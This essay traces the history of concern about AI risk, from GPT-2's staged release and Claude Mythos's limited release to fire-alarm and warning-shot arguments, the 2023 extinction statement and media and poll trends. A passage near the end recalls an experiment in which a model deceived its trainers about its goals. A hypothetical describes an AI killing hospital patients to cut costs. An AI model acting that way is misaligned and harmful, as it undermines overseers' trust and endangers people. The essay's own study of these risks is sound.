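People who worked on AI policy mostly welcomed the original decision to hold back the model, while many machine-learning researchers saw it as an attempt to attract the press, according to *GPT-2 kickstarted the conversation about publication norms in the AI research community* by CSET, a technology policy research centre at Georgetown University. After OpenAI set up a for-profit company in March 2019, Synced (2019) quoted a software engineer who wrote that he now saw why it had held back the model. OpenAI said it needed money for computing power and staff. The worries about the 2018 elections suggest that OpenAI's concern was real, although the evidence for them comes from employees' later recollections.

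Shevlane explains why the suspicion was hard to dispel. A laboratory that says its model is new enough to be dangerous is also claiming credit for an advance, and university researchers already resented the companies' skill at publicity. One critic joked on Twitter that GPT-2 was now dangerous because it had beaten the previous record on a test of predicting Wikipedia text by only 0.8 points. Improvement on such a test is a poor guide to how convincing a fake article is, but the critic had a point, since it is hard to say which step calls for secrecy when progress comes in small steps.

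As a partial remedy, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019) that a company withholding a model can still describe what the model does and why it is withholding it, so that others can judge whether the danger is a pretext. OpenAI did much of this, but *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), a post on the website of the teaching group fast.ai, pointed out that OpenAI had not specified how much text "at scale" meant, even though the whole worry was about abuse at scale.

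Critics also complained that OpenAI had closed off its science, and some suggested renaming it "ClosedAI". The EFF, a digital rights group, wanted OpenAI to give the full model to academics. Google had published BERT, an earlier language model, less than six months earlier, and BERT had already led to a great deal of new research. This complaint was stronger than the charge of publicity-seeking, because OpenAI could study only a few of the risks by itself, and turning researchers away gave them a reason to build their own copies.

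People also disagreed about how dangerous the model was. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* recalled the fake comments that had supported ending American net neutrality rules. Those comments were detected because their wording was nearly identical, whereas GPT-2 could word each one differently and so make the public appear to agree. The same magazine published an open letter asking for the model's release. The letter, as quoted in Wikipedia's article *GPT-2*, argued that the image editor Photoshop had done little damage because everyone knows about it. But a society takes time to learn about a technology, and OpenAI said it wanted to provide that time.

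### Replications and what they cost

The delay depended on nobody else publishing an equivalent model. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. The companies Hugging Face and AI21 Labs followed OpenAI's release schedule, although AI21 thought people were overestimating the danger of fake news.

Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI moved faster than OpenAI to release a similar model. In May they announced Grover, which they had trained to write news articles. They withheld the largest version from the public but sent it to researchers who asked by email, vetting them with little more than a web search for their names. Grover could also detect text it had generated, and its lead author, Rowan Zellers, argued that researchers needed access to such models to build defences. The team released everything in September.

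On 20 August OpenAI wrote that nobody had yet published a model of GPT-2's full size. Two days later Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, graduate students at Brown University, put one online. They had used about $500,000 worth of free computing from Google, most of it on ten attempts, the first of which turned out to be the best. Gokaslan told Shevlane that a patient person could replicate the model for less than $10,000. He thought Google was generous because it wanted to show how well its chips handled large models, and it asked the students to keep their release quiet. In September the software company Salesforce published a slightly larger model that could write in a chosen style, such as that of a conspiracy forum.

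Shevlane estimates that OpenAI delayed public access to a model like the full GPT-2 by four to seven months, and calls the staged release a partial success. The delay gave OpenAI time for the studies, but those studies did not produce a detector reliable enough to use alone.

### Rehearsing for more dangerous models

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, could have ended the delay much sooner. In June he announced that he had replicated GPT-2, using about $43,000 worth of free computing from Google, and would publish his copy unless someone changed his mind. Jack Clark, OpenAI's head of policy, told him about Russian disinformation campaigns. Leahy took this seriously but still leaned towards publishing. A researcher from MIRI then told him that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm, but that AI laboratories would one day build far more dangerous systems and the field should already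 be getting used to holding back when unsure. Leahy agreed at once and kept the model private. His copy later turned out to be much worse than GPT-2, so his decision mattered mainly as an example.

If the decision was a rehearsal, the weakness of GPT-2 is no objection to it, since it is better to practise on a model that can do little damage. *The hacker learns to trust*, a blog post about the episode, also identifies the passage about an experiment as the key one in OpenAI's announcement. But a rehearsal only works if people know it is one. OpenAI stated this purpose but put the malicious uses first, and readers who looked for a danger that matched the alarm felt misled.

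Crootof gave another reason for acting before anyone had proved harm. A laboratory can publish a model later, but it cannot take the model back once people have copied it. If it waits for proof of misuse, it is too late to prevent that misuse through secrecy. She also recognized that a laboratory that waited until it could rule out every future harm would never publish anything, and people would lose the benefits. A fixed delay, with studies to carry out in the meantime, avoids this problem, and OpenAI's release came close to that in practice.

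### Misuse, loss of control and the lesson of scale

The dangers OpenAI listed all involved people misusing GPT-2. Nobody was afraid that the model would resist being switched off. In 2016 the AI researcher Ian Goodfellow had called malicious use the most important issue in AI safety, and had criticised the field's preoccupation with superintelligent machines that pursue the wrong goals. The 2018 report on malicious use then raised the question of whether researchers should sometimes delay publication, and the staged release of GPT-2 started a public argument about it. The release was indirectly connected to concerns about loss of control, through people like the MIRI researcher who hoped that habits learned from dealing with misuse would help with loss of control too.

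GPT-2's abilities may have mattered more to people worried about control. OpenAI described the model as a direct scale-up of GPT and expected further gains from more data and computing power. Critics complained that the method was entirely conventional, but this was also a reason for concern. If a conventional method could improve so much with size, better models might need little more than money. The staged release made the effect of size easy to see, because anyone could compare four versions of the same model.

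In 2020 researchers put this pattern into a formula, which the study notes on GPT-2 also give:

L ∝ N<sup>−0.076</sup>

Here L is the model's average error in predicting text and N is its number of parameters. Doubling the parameters multiplies the error by 2<sup>−0.076</sup>, or about 0.95, a drop of roughly 5%. That is a small gain, but a company with enough money can keep doubling the parameters.

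Few people could have been confident of this in 2019. The Cornell results suggested the opposite, since most of the improvement came between the second and third sizes and little between the third and the largest. Later accounts of GPT-2 as the start of the age of scale were written with knowledge of GPT-3, which followed in 2020. The former intern's shock is better evidence because it dates from March 2019, but it was about the quality of the writing, not about losing control of AI.

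The two explanations also differ in how much depended on OpenAI. Without OpenAI, people would probably still have seen what larger models could do within months, because Google was already working on similar models. The argument over publication might have started much later, because in 2018 no other prominent laboratory was publicly calling for less openness on safety grounds. OpenAI's decision therefore more clearly caused the attention to misuse than it caused any new fear about control.

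### From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos

The 2019 debate did not produce an agreed rule. In March OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, a group of companies and non-profits, held a dinner to discuss the subject. Partnership on AI's *When is it appropriate to publish high-stakes AI research* reports a survey of an unscientific sample of 20 researchers. Some preferred openness in almost every case, some favoured a review before publication, and others wanted to share work only within trusted groups. They agreed that if the field restricted publication, everyone should follow the same procedure.

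Companies changed their behaviour anyway. Nvidia withheld an 8.3-billion-parameter model in 2019, and Microsoft withheld a 17-billion-parameter model in early 2020. The senior OpenAI employee told Shevlane that Nvidia wanted to avoid bad publicity and that Microsoft was concerned about the risks of generated text. The employee had an interest in seeing OpenAI's influence in these decisions, and Shevlane could not interview the researchers involved. Even so, fear of bad publicity is evidence of a new norm, since a few years earlier nobody would have criticised a company for publishing a language model.

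OpenAI moved from releasing models in steps to controlling access to them. It let people use GPT-3 through an online service but did not give them a copy. In 2021 it released CLIP, a model that matches images with text, in stages and learned that people were using it to steer image generators, a use OpenAI had hardly considered. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board should decide who gets early access, so that auditors could publish unflattering results without fear of losing access.

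These methods had limits. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that Stability AI offered access to its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 before releasing the model, but someone leaked the model after 12 days. *Publication decisions for large language models* reports that researchers at leading laboratories still had strong reasons to publish how they had trained their models, and that publishing this helped others build similar ones.

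The warning about GPT-2 probably reduced trust in OpenAI somewhat among researchers who already suspected it of exaggerating. Some people think it was a false alarm that also made later warnings less believable. GPT-2 did come to look harmless. By May 2024, a free program could train a GPT-2 model from scratch in 90 minutes on a single server (Willison (2024)). But several companies became more cautious after the episode, and at least some people were receptive to a much more serious warning in 2026.

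On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected partners, because it worried that attackers would use the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026), Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco were among those that could test it on their own products first. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, thought the restriction sounded necessary. The model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. This is only one person's reaction, but it suggests that concrete evidence of danger can persuade people regardless of what they thought of GPT-2.

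The two decisions are directly linked, because Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic, and Jack Clark both helped write the GPT-2 announcement. Anthropic also gave much the same reason for delay, that others needed time to prepare. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic published a 244-page description of the model without putting the model on sale. But Anthropic's partners had a much clearer task than the public had in 2019. They could find and repair specific flaws, whereas OpenAI could only ask people to be more sceptical of what they read.

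Two successors followed on 9 June, according to the unofficial website mythos.one. Fable 5 was for general use and passed high-risk requests to a different model, while Mythos 5 lifted some of these safeguards for trusted partners. OpenAI had released GPT-2 one size at a time, and anyone could download a version once it was public. Anthropic instead applied different safeguards to different users.

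## The view that none of these was the turning point

Concern about advanced AI grew between 2014 and 2022, but *Superintelligence*, the Puerto Rico conference, AlphaGo and GPT-2 may have had little to do with it. Some people who hold this view credit steady progress in machine learning, which they say produced both the events and the worry. Others credit the people who spent years writing, recruiting and founding institutes. Still others think that little of lasting importance changed until ChatGPT.

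### Progress, groundwork or ChatGPT

If progress in AI drove the concern, the four events were only symptoms of that progress. AlphaGo and GPT-2 were products of deep learning, and Bostrom found readers at a time when computers had begun to recognise images and speech. David Krueger, who teaches machine learning at the University of Montreal, is an early example of someone who became concerned because of progress. In *Facing AI extinction*, Krueger (2023) recalled that before the deep learning revolution of 2012 he had not expected human-level AI in his lifetime. He later told Canadian members of parliament that in 2012, before any of the four events, he watched Geoffrey Hinton's online lectures and realised that deep learning might produce superintelligence within a few decades.

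But Krueger was already worried that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. In his memoir *Diary of a Doomer*, he writes that as far as he knows he was only the second person to enter the field largely for that reason. Many researchers saw the same results in 2012, but hardly any drew his conclusion. Progress made the danger seem near to someone who already believed in it, but this explanation requires that progress also convinced people who didn't.

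Those who credit groundwork can say where such beliefs came from. Even Soares, who called Puerto Rico the turning point, traced much of its momentum to earlier meetings and blogs. On this view, an event mostly reveals how many people were already persuaded. But anyone can find groundwork behind a success, and few people write the history of institutes and blogs that led nowhere. MIRI had been working since 2000, so supporters of this view still have to explain why the effort began to succeed around 2014.

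The case for ChatGPT as the turning point starts with the size of its audience. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) begins its account of rising concern in March 2023, when FLI published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. It describes the concern as moving from the fringe to a mainstream political priority in under three years. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of public discussion about ChatGPT, argues that scholars should treat product launches as focusing events too, because people use them to voice worries and find others who share them. Anyone could try ChatGPT before forming an opinion about the technology, which was impossible with AlphaGo and took some effort with GPT-2.

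### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

A more radical argument is that no event short of general AI itself could settle the matter. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Five of eight groups of three students did not report the smoke, even when it made them cough. Students reacted 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky thinks each student tried to look calm while checking on the others, who were also trying to look calm.

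A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false. But everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky calls this common knowledge. He was arguing against people who wanted to put off work on alignment until general AI was clearly close, and he gave five reasons:

1. A distant danger can still require work today. If astronomers saw aliens who would land in thirty years, people would start preparing at once.
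2. Great inventions often seem decades away until just before they arrive. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one.
3. The timing of a breakthrough depends on the people who know most. Everyone outside the leading project has only average knowledge, so to them the problem still looks unsolved.
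4. Researchers judge difficulty by the tools they have now, and tools improve. Yudkowsky estimated that one student in 2017 could do in a week whatever the whole field had been able to do with neural networks about five years earlier.
5. Confident predictions that general AI is far off have no real model behind them. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of famous researchers for the least impressive feat that they were very confident AI could not manage within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers.

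He backed up the last point with a survey of 352 researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. Those asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people gave even odds of this happening within 121 years. Those asked about every task instead of every occupation gave even odds within 44 years.

Yudkowsky concluded that every sign of danger would be open to dispute. He took AlphaGo as evidence that fairly general methods would go further than expected, but he knew anyone could reply that Go had turned out to be easy, as chess had. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quoted his warning that people unwilling to act under uncertainty would act too late to help much, if they acted at all.

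His second reason is the weakest, because he picked inventors who had been too pessimistic. He admits that people also said "fifty years" when it was true. But he only needed to show that experts could not tell whether general AI was near and so would not agree, and the survey is good evidence for that.

The argument does not rule out turning points, because an event can permanently raise attention without persuading everyone that it is time to act. In the same essay, Yudkowsky wrote that Musk's tweet about *Superintelligence* had amounted to "heaving a rock through the Overton Window", meaning the range of opinions people can voice and still seem respectable.

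### Do people need an alarm?

Grace (2021) replied that even real fire alarms do not work as Yudkowsky described. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by unconcerned actors stayed put even though an alarm was also ringing. All ten people who died in a 1979 fire at a Woolworths shop were in the restaurant, where some customers had wanted to finish their meals. Grace suspects that alarms mostly help by waking people up, or because someone in authority insists that everyone leave.

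She thinks people normally escape danger gradually. One person mentions a smell, another agrees that it might be smoke, and a third gets up to look. Fear of embarrassment slows this down but does not stop it. Concern about the ozone layer and recombinant DNA spread in much this way from a few people who worried early, and no single discovery convinced everyone. Yudkowsky could accept this history and still doubt that people will act fast enough on AI.

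Grace also thought that Hawking's warning was more like an alarm than AlphaGo was. A respected scientist had taken responsibility for judging the danger, so others could point to him instead of defending their own judgement. This is a good reason to consider the 2014 warnings a plausible cause of the growing attention to AI safety, even though they contained no new evidence about AI. She added that people have to build such alarms deliberately.

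Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, went further in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023), arguing that events had proved Yudkowsky's picture wrong. Within a year of ChatGPT's release there had been a statement by leading scientists about extinction, a hearing in Congress, an American executive order and an international summit, all while AI was still relatively harmless. He thought the timing suggested that the main cause was advances in language models rather than any special effort by effective altruists.

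The timing suggests that language models set off the response. But some of Barnett's examples, including the pause letter and the extinction statement, came from non-profits that already cared about the risk. His argument explains why the response came in 2023 better than it explains why so much of it was about extinction and not just jobs or cheating at school.

### Risk awareness moments

Yudkowsky's alarm has to reach everybody at once. The "risk awareness moment" is a looser idea. It is the point after which a given audience is so concerned about extreme risks from AI that extreme measures become possible, though not inevitable. These measures would otherwise be unthinkable or very burdensome, such as closely monitoring what the largest data centres are computing.

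Each audience can have its own turning point, or none. An agreement between AI companies might only require their leaders to be worried enough, while a national law would require officials, and perhaps voters, to be. The cause could be an accident, a book, a film or a warning from a public figure. An audience may become that worried suddenly, in several jumps, or so gradually that no single event contributed much. Even then, rival countries may fail to agree on anything, and some people may decide that the benefits of AI are worth the risk.

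None of the four candidates brought any audience to such a point. The 2015 letter called for research, and OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-2 applied only to its own model. But an event can be a turning point without having that large an effect, and each of these could have moved one audience part of the way. The idea describes how concerned people are better than it explains why, since it fits almost any cause and any pace of change.

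Newcomers and experts can react differently to the same event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers of 89 people who attended a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. Their median estimate of the probability that unimpeded AI development would lead to human extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among people who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Among self-described experts, nobody raised it and 20% lowered it. A historian who interviewed only the experts would have concluded that the event persuaded no one. However, the attendees had chosen to come and were already worried, and a survey taken straight after the event cannot show whether the change lasted.

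### Waiting for a warning shot

Some people in AI safety hope for a warning shot, a smaller AI disaster that would make everyone take the larger danger seriously. About eight weeks before ChatGPT came out, Soares (2022) doubted that one would have this effect in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*. He noted that even after COVID-19, governments had not done what was needed to prevent worse pandemics.

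Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, set out a fuller case in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* (2025). She imagined an AI system that kills several thousand intensive-care patients because it has decided their deaths would minimise cost and suffering. The news would come out one hospital at a time. Early reports might blame a power cut or a faulty update, and by the time investigators found the cause, much of the public would have lost interest. In her view, a warning works only if people already know what such an event would mean, recognise it quickly and can see what to do next.

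Her best example comes from AI safety itself. She recalls that before ChatGPT, people in the field agreed that development should stop if anyone observed a model deceiving its trainers about its goals. When an Anthropic experiment found behaviour of this kind, experts argued about whether it was what they had meant, and development continued.

*Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, makes a related argument. It says that any AI that fails clumsily enough for people to survive will be much weaker than a superintelligence, so companies can respond that the solution is a smarter model. It also notes that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them, because some officials already wanted to. A shock tends to help whoever has a plan ready, much as Kingdon wrote of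 policy windows.

Others are less gloomy. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that AI abilities have proved uneven enough that visible failures will come before a catastrophe, so people should prepare for ambiguous ones. *Warning shots* (2026), from the newsletter *The Real AI*, argues that concern can grow without a disaster. Its author has watched more and more people become concerned over more than 15 years, and very quickly since the start of 2026. The post compares AI to nuclear weapons, whose power governments understood before anyone had detonated one. One person's experience is weak evidence, but it matches Grace's account of concern that builds gradually.

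Oren Etzioni, the critic of Bostrom who signed the 2015 letter, had proposed watching for "canaries", advances that would show human-level AI was getting close. A commenter in the forum discussion *New article from Oren Etzioni* objected that this is safe only if there is ample time between the canaries and human-level AI. Etzioni would need to know how long that gap is, and Yudkowsky thought nobody could know this.

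### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are useful test cases because both signed the open letter in 2015 and became prominent for warning about AI's dangers in 2023.

In 2015 Hinton already doubted that people could control a machine more intelligent than they are, but he thought such machines were many decades away. By May 2023 he had changed his mind about the timing. Fortune (2023) quoted him saying the existential risk was "close enough that we ought to be working very hard right now", although he called a pause in development "utterly unrealistic".

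Hinton does not credit any of the four events, and he does not quite credit ChatGPT either. In a 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he said that ChatGPT changed things for the general population. His own view changed when he realised something about the kind of digital intelligence people were building. According to the University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation*, he came to think that the digital intelligence behind ChatGPT and Google's PaLM might have an unexpected advantage over human intelligence. Identical copies of a model can each learn something different and share it at once, whereas people have to explain things to one another slowly. His case fits the progress explanation best, since he was worried by the nature of the new systems and not by the public reaction to one of them.

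Bengio's case more directly supports the view that ChatGPT was the turning point. In 2015 he suspected that growing complexity would prevent an intelligence explosion. The podcast The Diary Of A CEO later quoted him as saying "I should have seen this coming much earlier". He explained that he had not paid much attention to catastrophic risks until ChatGPT came out and he realised that his grandson might not have a life in 20 years.

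His signature therefore counts against the 2015 letter as a turning point in what leading researchers believed. By his own account, he signed it and still gave the danger little attention, which was easy because the letter did not mention extinction. Krueger's testimony also counts against the letter. He went to study under Bengio hoping to learn why the experts were not worried, and found that nobody was really thinking about it. He told the members of parliament that extinction was a taboo subject for most of his time in the field, which is hard to reconcile with Tegmark's memory that much of the taboo disappeared after Puerto Rico.

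Bengio's signature is slight evidence that the letter helped prepare him for his later change of mind, when he did not have to invent the arguments or look for people who shared them. Hinton's doubts in 2015 suggest that both men may also remember their earlier views as simpler than they were.

### The extinction statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* reported more than 350 signatories who worked in AI. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) named Hinton, Bengio, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis first, and Dario Amodei also signed.

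This speed is the best evidence that ChatGPT does not fully explain the attention to AI safety. A chatbot that writes essays and computer code gives its users no obvious reason to think of extinction. Somebody had to have already worked out the argument that AI could cause it, and Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom had. All five of these signatories had also signed either the 2015 letter or the 2017 Asilomar principles. Altman and Musk had founded OpenAI, the company that made ChatGPT, partly out of fear of advanced AI.

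But the arguments and most of these people were in place by 2017, and no comparable statement followed for six years. Hinton and Bengio, the two most respected scientists on the list, were not yet alarmed. The earlier work explains why the statement could come so quickly and why it was about extinction, but ChatGPT and the advances behind it are the obvious reasons it came in 2023.

The Center was also trying to create the kind of alarm that Yudkowsky had said would never sound. In the introduction to its *Statement on AI Risk*, it wrote that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to "create common knowledge" of how many experts shared those concerns. A week later Andrew Ng, who had once compared the worry to overpopulation on Mars, replied in *Existential Risk?* (2023) that he respected Hinton and Bengio but struggled to see how AI could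 pose any meaningful risk of extinction. The statement made it widely known that leading experts were worried, which made the subject safer to raise, but experts still disagreed about whether the danger was real.

### What each explanation predicts

The three explanations lead to different expectations about press coverage, opinion polls, research, funding and government action.

| Explanation | What should have happened | What would count against it |
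|---|---|---|
| Progress in machine learning | Attention to safety rises along with technical advances, including little-publicised ones, and the four events cause only brief bumps | A lasting jump after the book or the 2015 letter, neither of which contained a technical advance |
| Years of groundwork | Staff, money and organisations grow steadily from before 2014, well ahead of press and public interest | Funding and staff stay flat until one event and then leap |
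| ChatGPT | Press, public and government attention stays low until November 2022, then rises sharply and remains high | A large and lasting rise before that date |

More than one of these explanations could be right, since funders may have responded to years of persuasion and voters to ChatGPT. Technical progress and ChatGPT are the hardest to separate, because ChatGPT was a product of that progress. GPT-3 can help separate them because it was a large technical advance in 2020 that few people outside the field used, whereas ChatGPT gave the public an improved version of the same technology. If attention rose strongly in 2020, the technology mattered most, but if it rose only after November 2022, public access did.

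All of these comparisons require sorting articles about AI by content as well as counting them, because most may have nothing to do with safety. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of the Swedish debate since ChatGPT, classified each text by whether it stressed short-term risks, long-term risks or no risk. If researchers sorted coverage from 2014 onwards in the same way, they could tell whether an event had drawn attention to loss of control or only to AI in general.

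## Did press coverage and public worry rise?

The longest record that sorts AI coverage by content comes from *The New York Times*. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) used the more than three million articles the newspaper published between January 1986 and May 2016. Eric Horvitz had co-chaired the AAAI panel that in 2009 doubted people would lose control of AI. He and Ethan Fast extracted the more than 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot" and paid three people to read each one. The readers rated how optimistic or pessimistic each paragraph was and marked the hopes and concerns it expressed from a list, which included losing control of powerful AI systems.

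The share of the newspaper's articles that mentioned AI began to climb steeply in late 2009. Throughout the thirty years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. But the share of AI articles that mentioned a fear of losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and recent years.

Coverage of AI therefore rose sharply nearly five years before *Superintelligence*, and also before the deep learning results of 2012. Fast and Horvitz do not know why, but they mention a revival of neural networks and a front-page story about Horvitz's own panel. One of their examples of the fear of losing control is a 2009 article about computer scientists debating whether to limit research, so the newspaper's readers had seen the idea well before Bostrom's book. The newspaper also covered the warnings of 2014. Fast and Horvitz quote a 2015 article on why Musk and Hawking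 were worried, and they list "doomsday" as a keyword for AI articles from 2010 to 2015, but not for any earlier period.

Fast and Horvitz found only 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years, about eight a year, so a few articles could noticeably change a year's result. They also counted a concern as present if just one of three readers ticked it. When they checked this rule on another concern, military uses of AI, 81% of the mentions counted were real. If the rule was equally accurate for loss of control, about 44 of the 231 mentions would be mistakes. Requiring two votes removed all the false mentions of military uses but missed 41% of the real ones.

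Fast and Horvitz grouped articles by calendar year, which is too coarse to separate the effect of *Superintelligence* from that of the Puerto Rico letter. Their data end two months after AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, too soon to tell whether any effect of the match lasted.

To see whether the trend went beyond one newspaper, the researchers used the readers' labels to train a program to recognise the fear of losing control. They ran it on every Reddit post from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned artificial intelligence. In a sample of 100 posts, the program was right about 80% of the time. The fear grew on Reddit much as it had in the newspaper. This supports the newspaper finding, but Reddit users often discuss news stories, so the two trends are not fully independent.

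### Why another search dates the rise to 2017

Brigitte Nerlich, who studies how people talk about science, found a later rise. For *Artificial intelligence and existential risk* (2023), she searched the news database Nexis for English-language articles containing both "existential risk" and a term for AI. She found over 2,000 since 2005, with a clear upturn only from around 2017, although the caption of her graph dates it to after 2018.

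Much of the difference probably comes from her search phrase, "existential risk", so her count partly measures how a philosopher's term spread among journalists. In 2014 Musk called AI an existential *threat*, and Hawking spoke of the end of the human race. Her search would have missed stories quoting these remarks unless they also contained "existential risk". In July 2017 *The Independent* quoted Musk as calling AI "a fundamental existential risk for civilisation". The search would catch that article, though his message had hardly changed. It would also catch any article on AI that quoted someone from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, even if that person was not discussing existential risk.

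Nerlich also counted articles, whereas Fast and Horvitz measured the share of AI articles that expressed fear of losing control. A count and a share can move in opposite directions. CSET's *Contending Frames* describes an analysis of over 4,000 articles from 2012 to 2019, in which the number presenting AI as a race kept growing but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015. And because Nerlich searched in June 2023, when newspapers were running many warnings of extinction, a modest rise in 2014 would hardly show on her graph.

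Her reading of about 200 British articles is more informative about the 2014 warnings than her count. Ray Kurzweil's name disappeared from the articles after 2007, but Bostrom's kept appearing, and Musk's appeared more often from 2015. "Boy, can the demon play Go," a *Financial Times* columnist wrote when DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, recalling Musk's remark three years earlier about summoning the demon.

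Other researchers mostly place the rise in AI coverage between these two dates. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) reviewed earlier work and reported that its clearest trend was an increase in articles starting around 2014 to 2016. That timing fits the book, the conference and AlphaGo equally well, as well as the progress of deep learning. *The news framing of artificial intelligence* (Nguyen and Hekman, 2022) examined 3,098 articles from four British and American outlets and found that AI spread quickly through the news in the mid-2010s and that coverage became more critical over time. One reporter, Cade Metz, wrote more than 200 of the articles, so an outlet hiring a specialist can look like a change in public interest.

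Nguyen and Hekman also found that coverage had declined since 2018. This counts against GPT-2 as a turning point for the press, at least in the outlets they studied. Alarm about the model in February 2019 led to many headlines, but it did not start a lasting rise in AI news.

### The Monmouth polls of 2015 and 2023

Newspapers are only a rough guide to what the public thinks. Monmouth University asked Americans how worried they were that intelligent machines could one day threaten the existence of the human race. In the spring of 2015, 44% were very or somewhat worried. When Monmouth University (2023) repeated the question in late January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, 55% were.

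The rise is probably real, though its size is uncertain. The margin of error was 3.1 points in 2015 and 5.7 in 2023, and the margin for the difference between the two polls is

√(3.1² + 5.7²) ≈ 6.5 points

so worry rose by somewhere between about 4 and 18 points. The true range is a little wider, because the pollsters adjusted only the 2023 margin for the design of their sample.

Between 2015 and 2023, people became more worried that AI might threaten human survival, but not more pessimistic about AI in general. The share who expected it to do more harm than good was 42% in 2015 and 41% in 2023, and another pollster had found 39% in 1987. Answers about jobs and the quality of life also stayed almost the same.

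Two polls cannot show when the worry grew. It could have risen by about 1.4 points a year, or stayed at 44% until November 2022 and then jumped. It could also have risen sharply after AlphaGo and fallen back before rising again. *Superintelligence*, the 2014 warnings and the Puerto Rico letter all came before the first poll, so the polls cannot show whether 44% was already a rise or Americans had felt that way for years.

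The breakdown by age also raises doubt about whether ChatGPT made people more worried. Among people aged 18 to 34, the share who had heard a lot about recent developments in AI rose from 12% to 45%, the largest increase of any age group, but the share who were worried rose only from 42% to 46%. Among people aged 55 and over, the worried share rose from 49% to 61%. Groups this small have wide margins of error. Still, in both polls people who had heard a lot about AI were about as worried as those who had heard little, which is hard to explain if news about AI caused their worry.

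### Polls from the years between

Several pollsters asked about the danger from AI between 2016 and 2022, but nearly all used different questions. Two days after AlphaGo's match ended, Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016) reported a British Science Association survey in which 36% thought AI threatened humanity's long-term survival. In April 2017, Morning Consult's *What Americans Are Most Worried About When It Comes to Robots* (2017) reported that Americans were less afraid of AI outpacing people than of having a robot operate on them. Yet AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022) reports that half the people in that poll agreed that AI was humanity's greatest existential threat.

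In 2018, Brookings, a think tank in Washington, found that 32% of Americans considered AI a threat to human beings. In April 2019, the pollster Scott Rasmussen put the figure at 57%. Differences between the questions explain this apparent near-doubling of public fear in the months around the GPT-2 announcement. Brookings let people answer that they did not know, and 44% chose that answer. Among those who gave an opinion, 57% called AI a threat, the same share as in Rasmussen's poll.

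Rasmussen had asked his question before, in November 2018, so his two polls are the best available test of GPT-2's effect on the public. Hot Air's *Poll* (2019) reports that the share who saw a threat rose by three points between the November and April polls. The April poll covered 1,004 registered voters, according to the television station KREM. If the November sample was about as large, a difference of up to four points could be due to chance. GPT-2 may have worried a few more people, but the polls do not establish that it did.

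Some Americans thought the worst case was possible when a pollster described it to them. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports a June 2018 survey of 2,000 people about machines that could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than a typical person. It found that 34% expected such machines to harm humanity on balance, and 12% thought the result could be extremely bad, possibly extinction. The survey took place more than two years after AlphaGo and before GPT-2, but GovAI had no earlier survey to compare it with.

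The most useful polling series comes from Britain, where YouGov asked people in September 2016, January 2022 and mid-2023 to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. The share choosing "Robots / artificial intelligence" rose from 5% to 7% and then to 17% (YouGov 2023). The first poll came two years after *Superintelligence* and six months after AlphaGo's match. Even if those two events and the Puerto Rico conference had all raised the figure, it was still only 5%.

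This question can pick up a sudden change in opinion. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, YouGov found that the share choosing nuclear war had jumped from 43% to 61% within weeks. The share choosing AI showed no similar jump between 2016 and early 2022, but YouGov did not ask the question in the years between, so it could have missed a brief jump after GPT-2.

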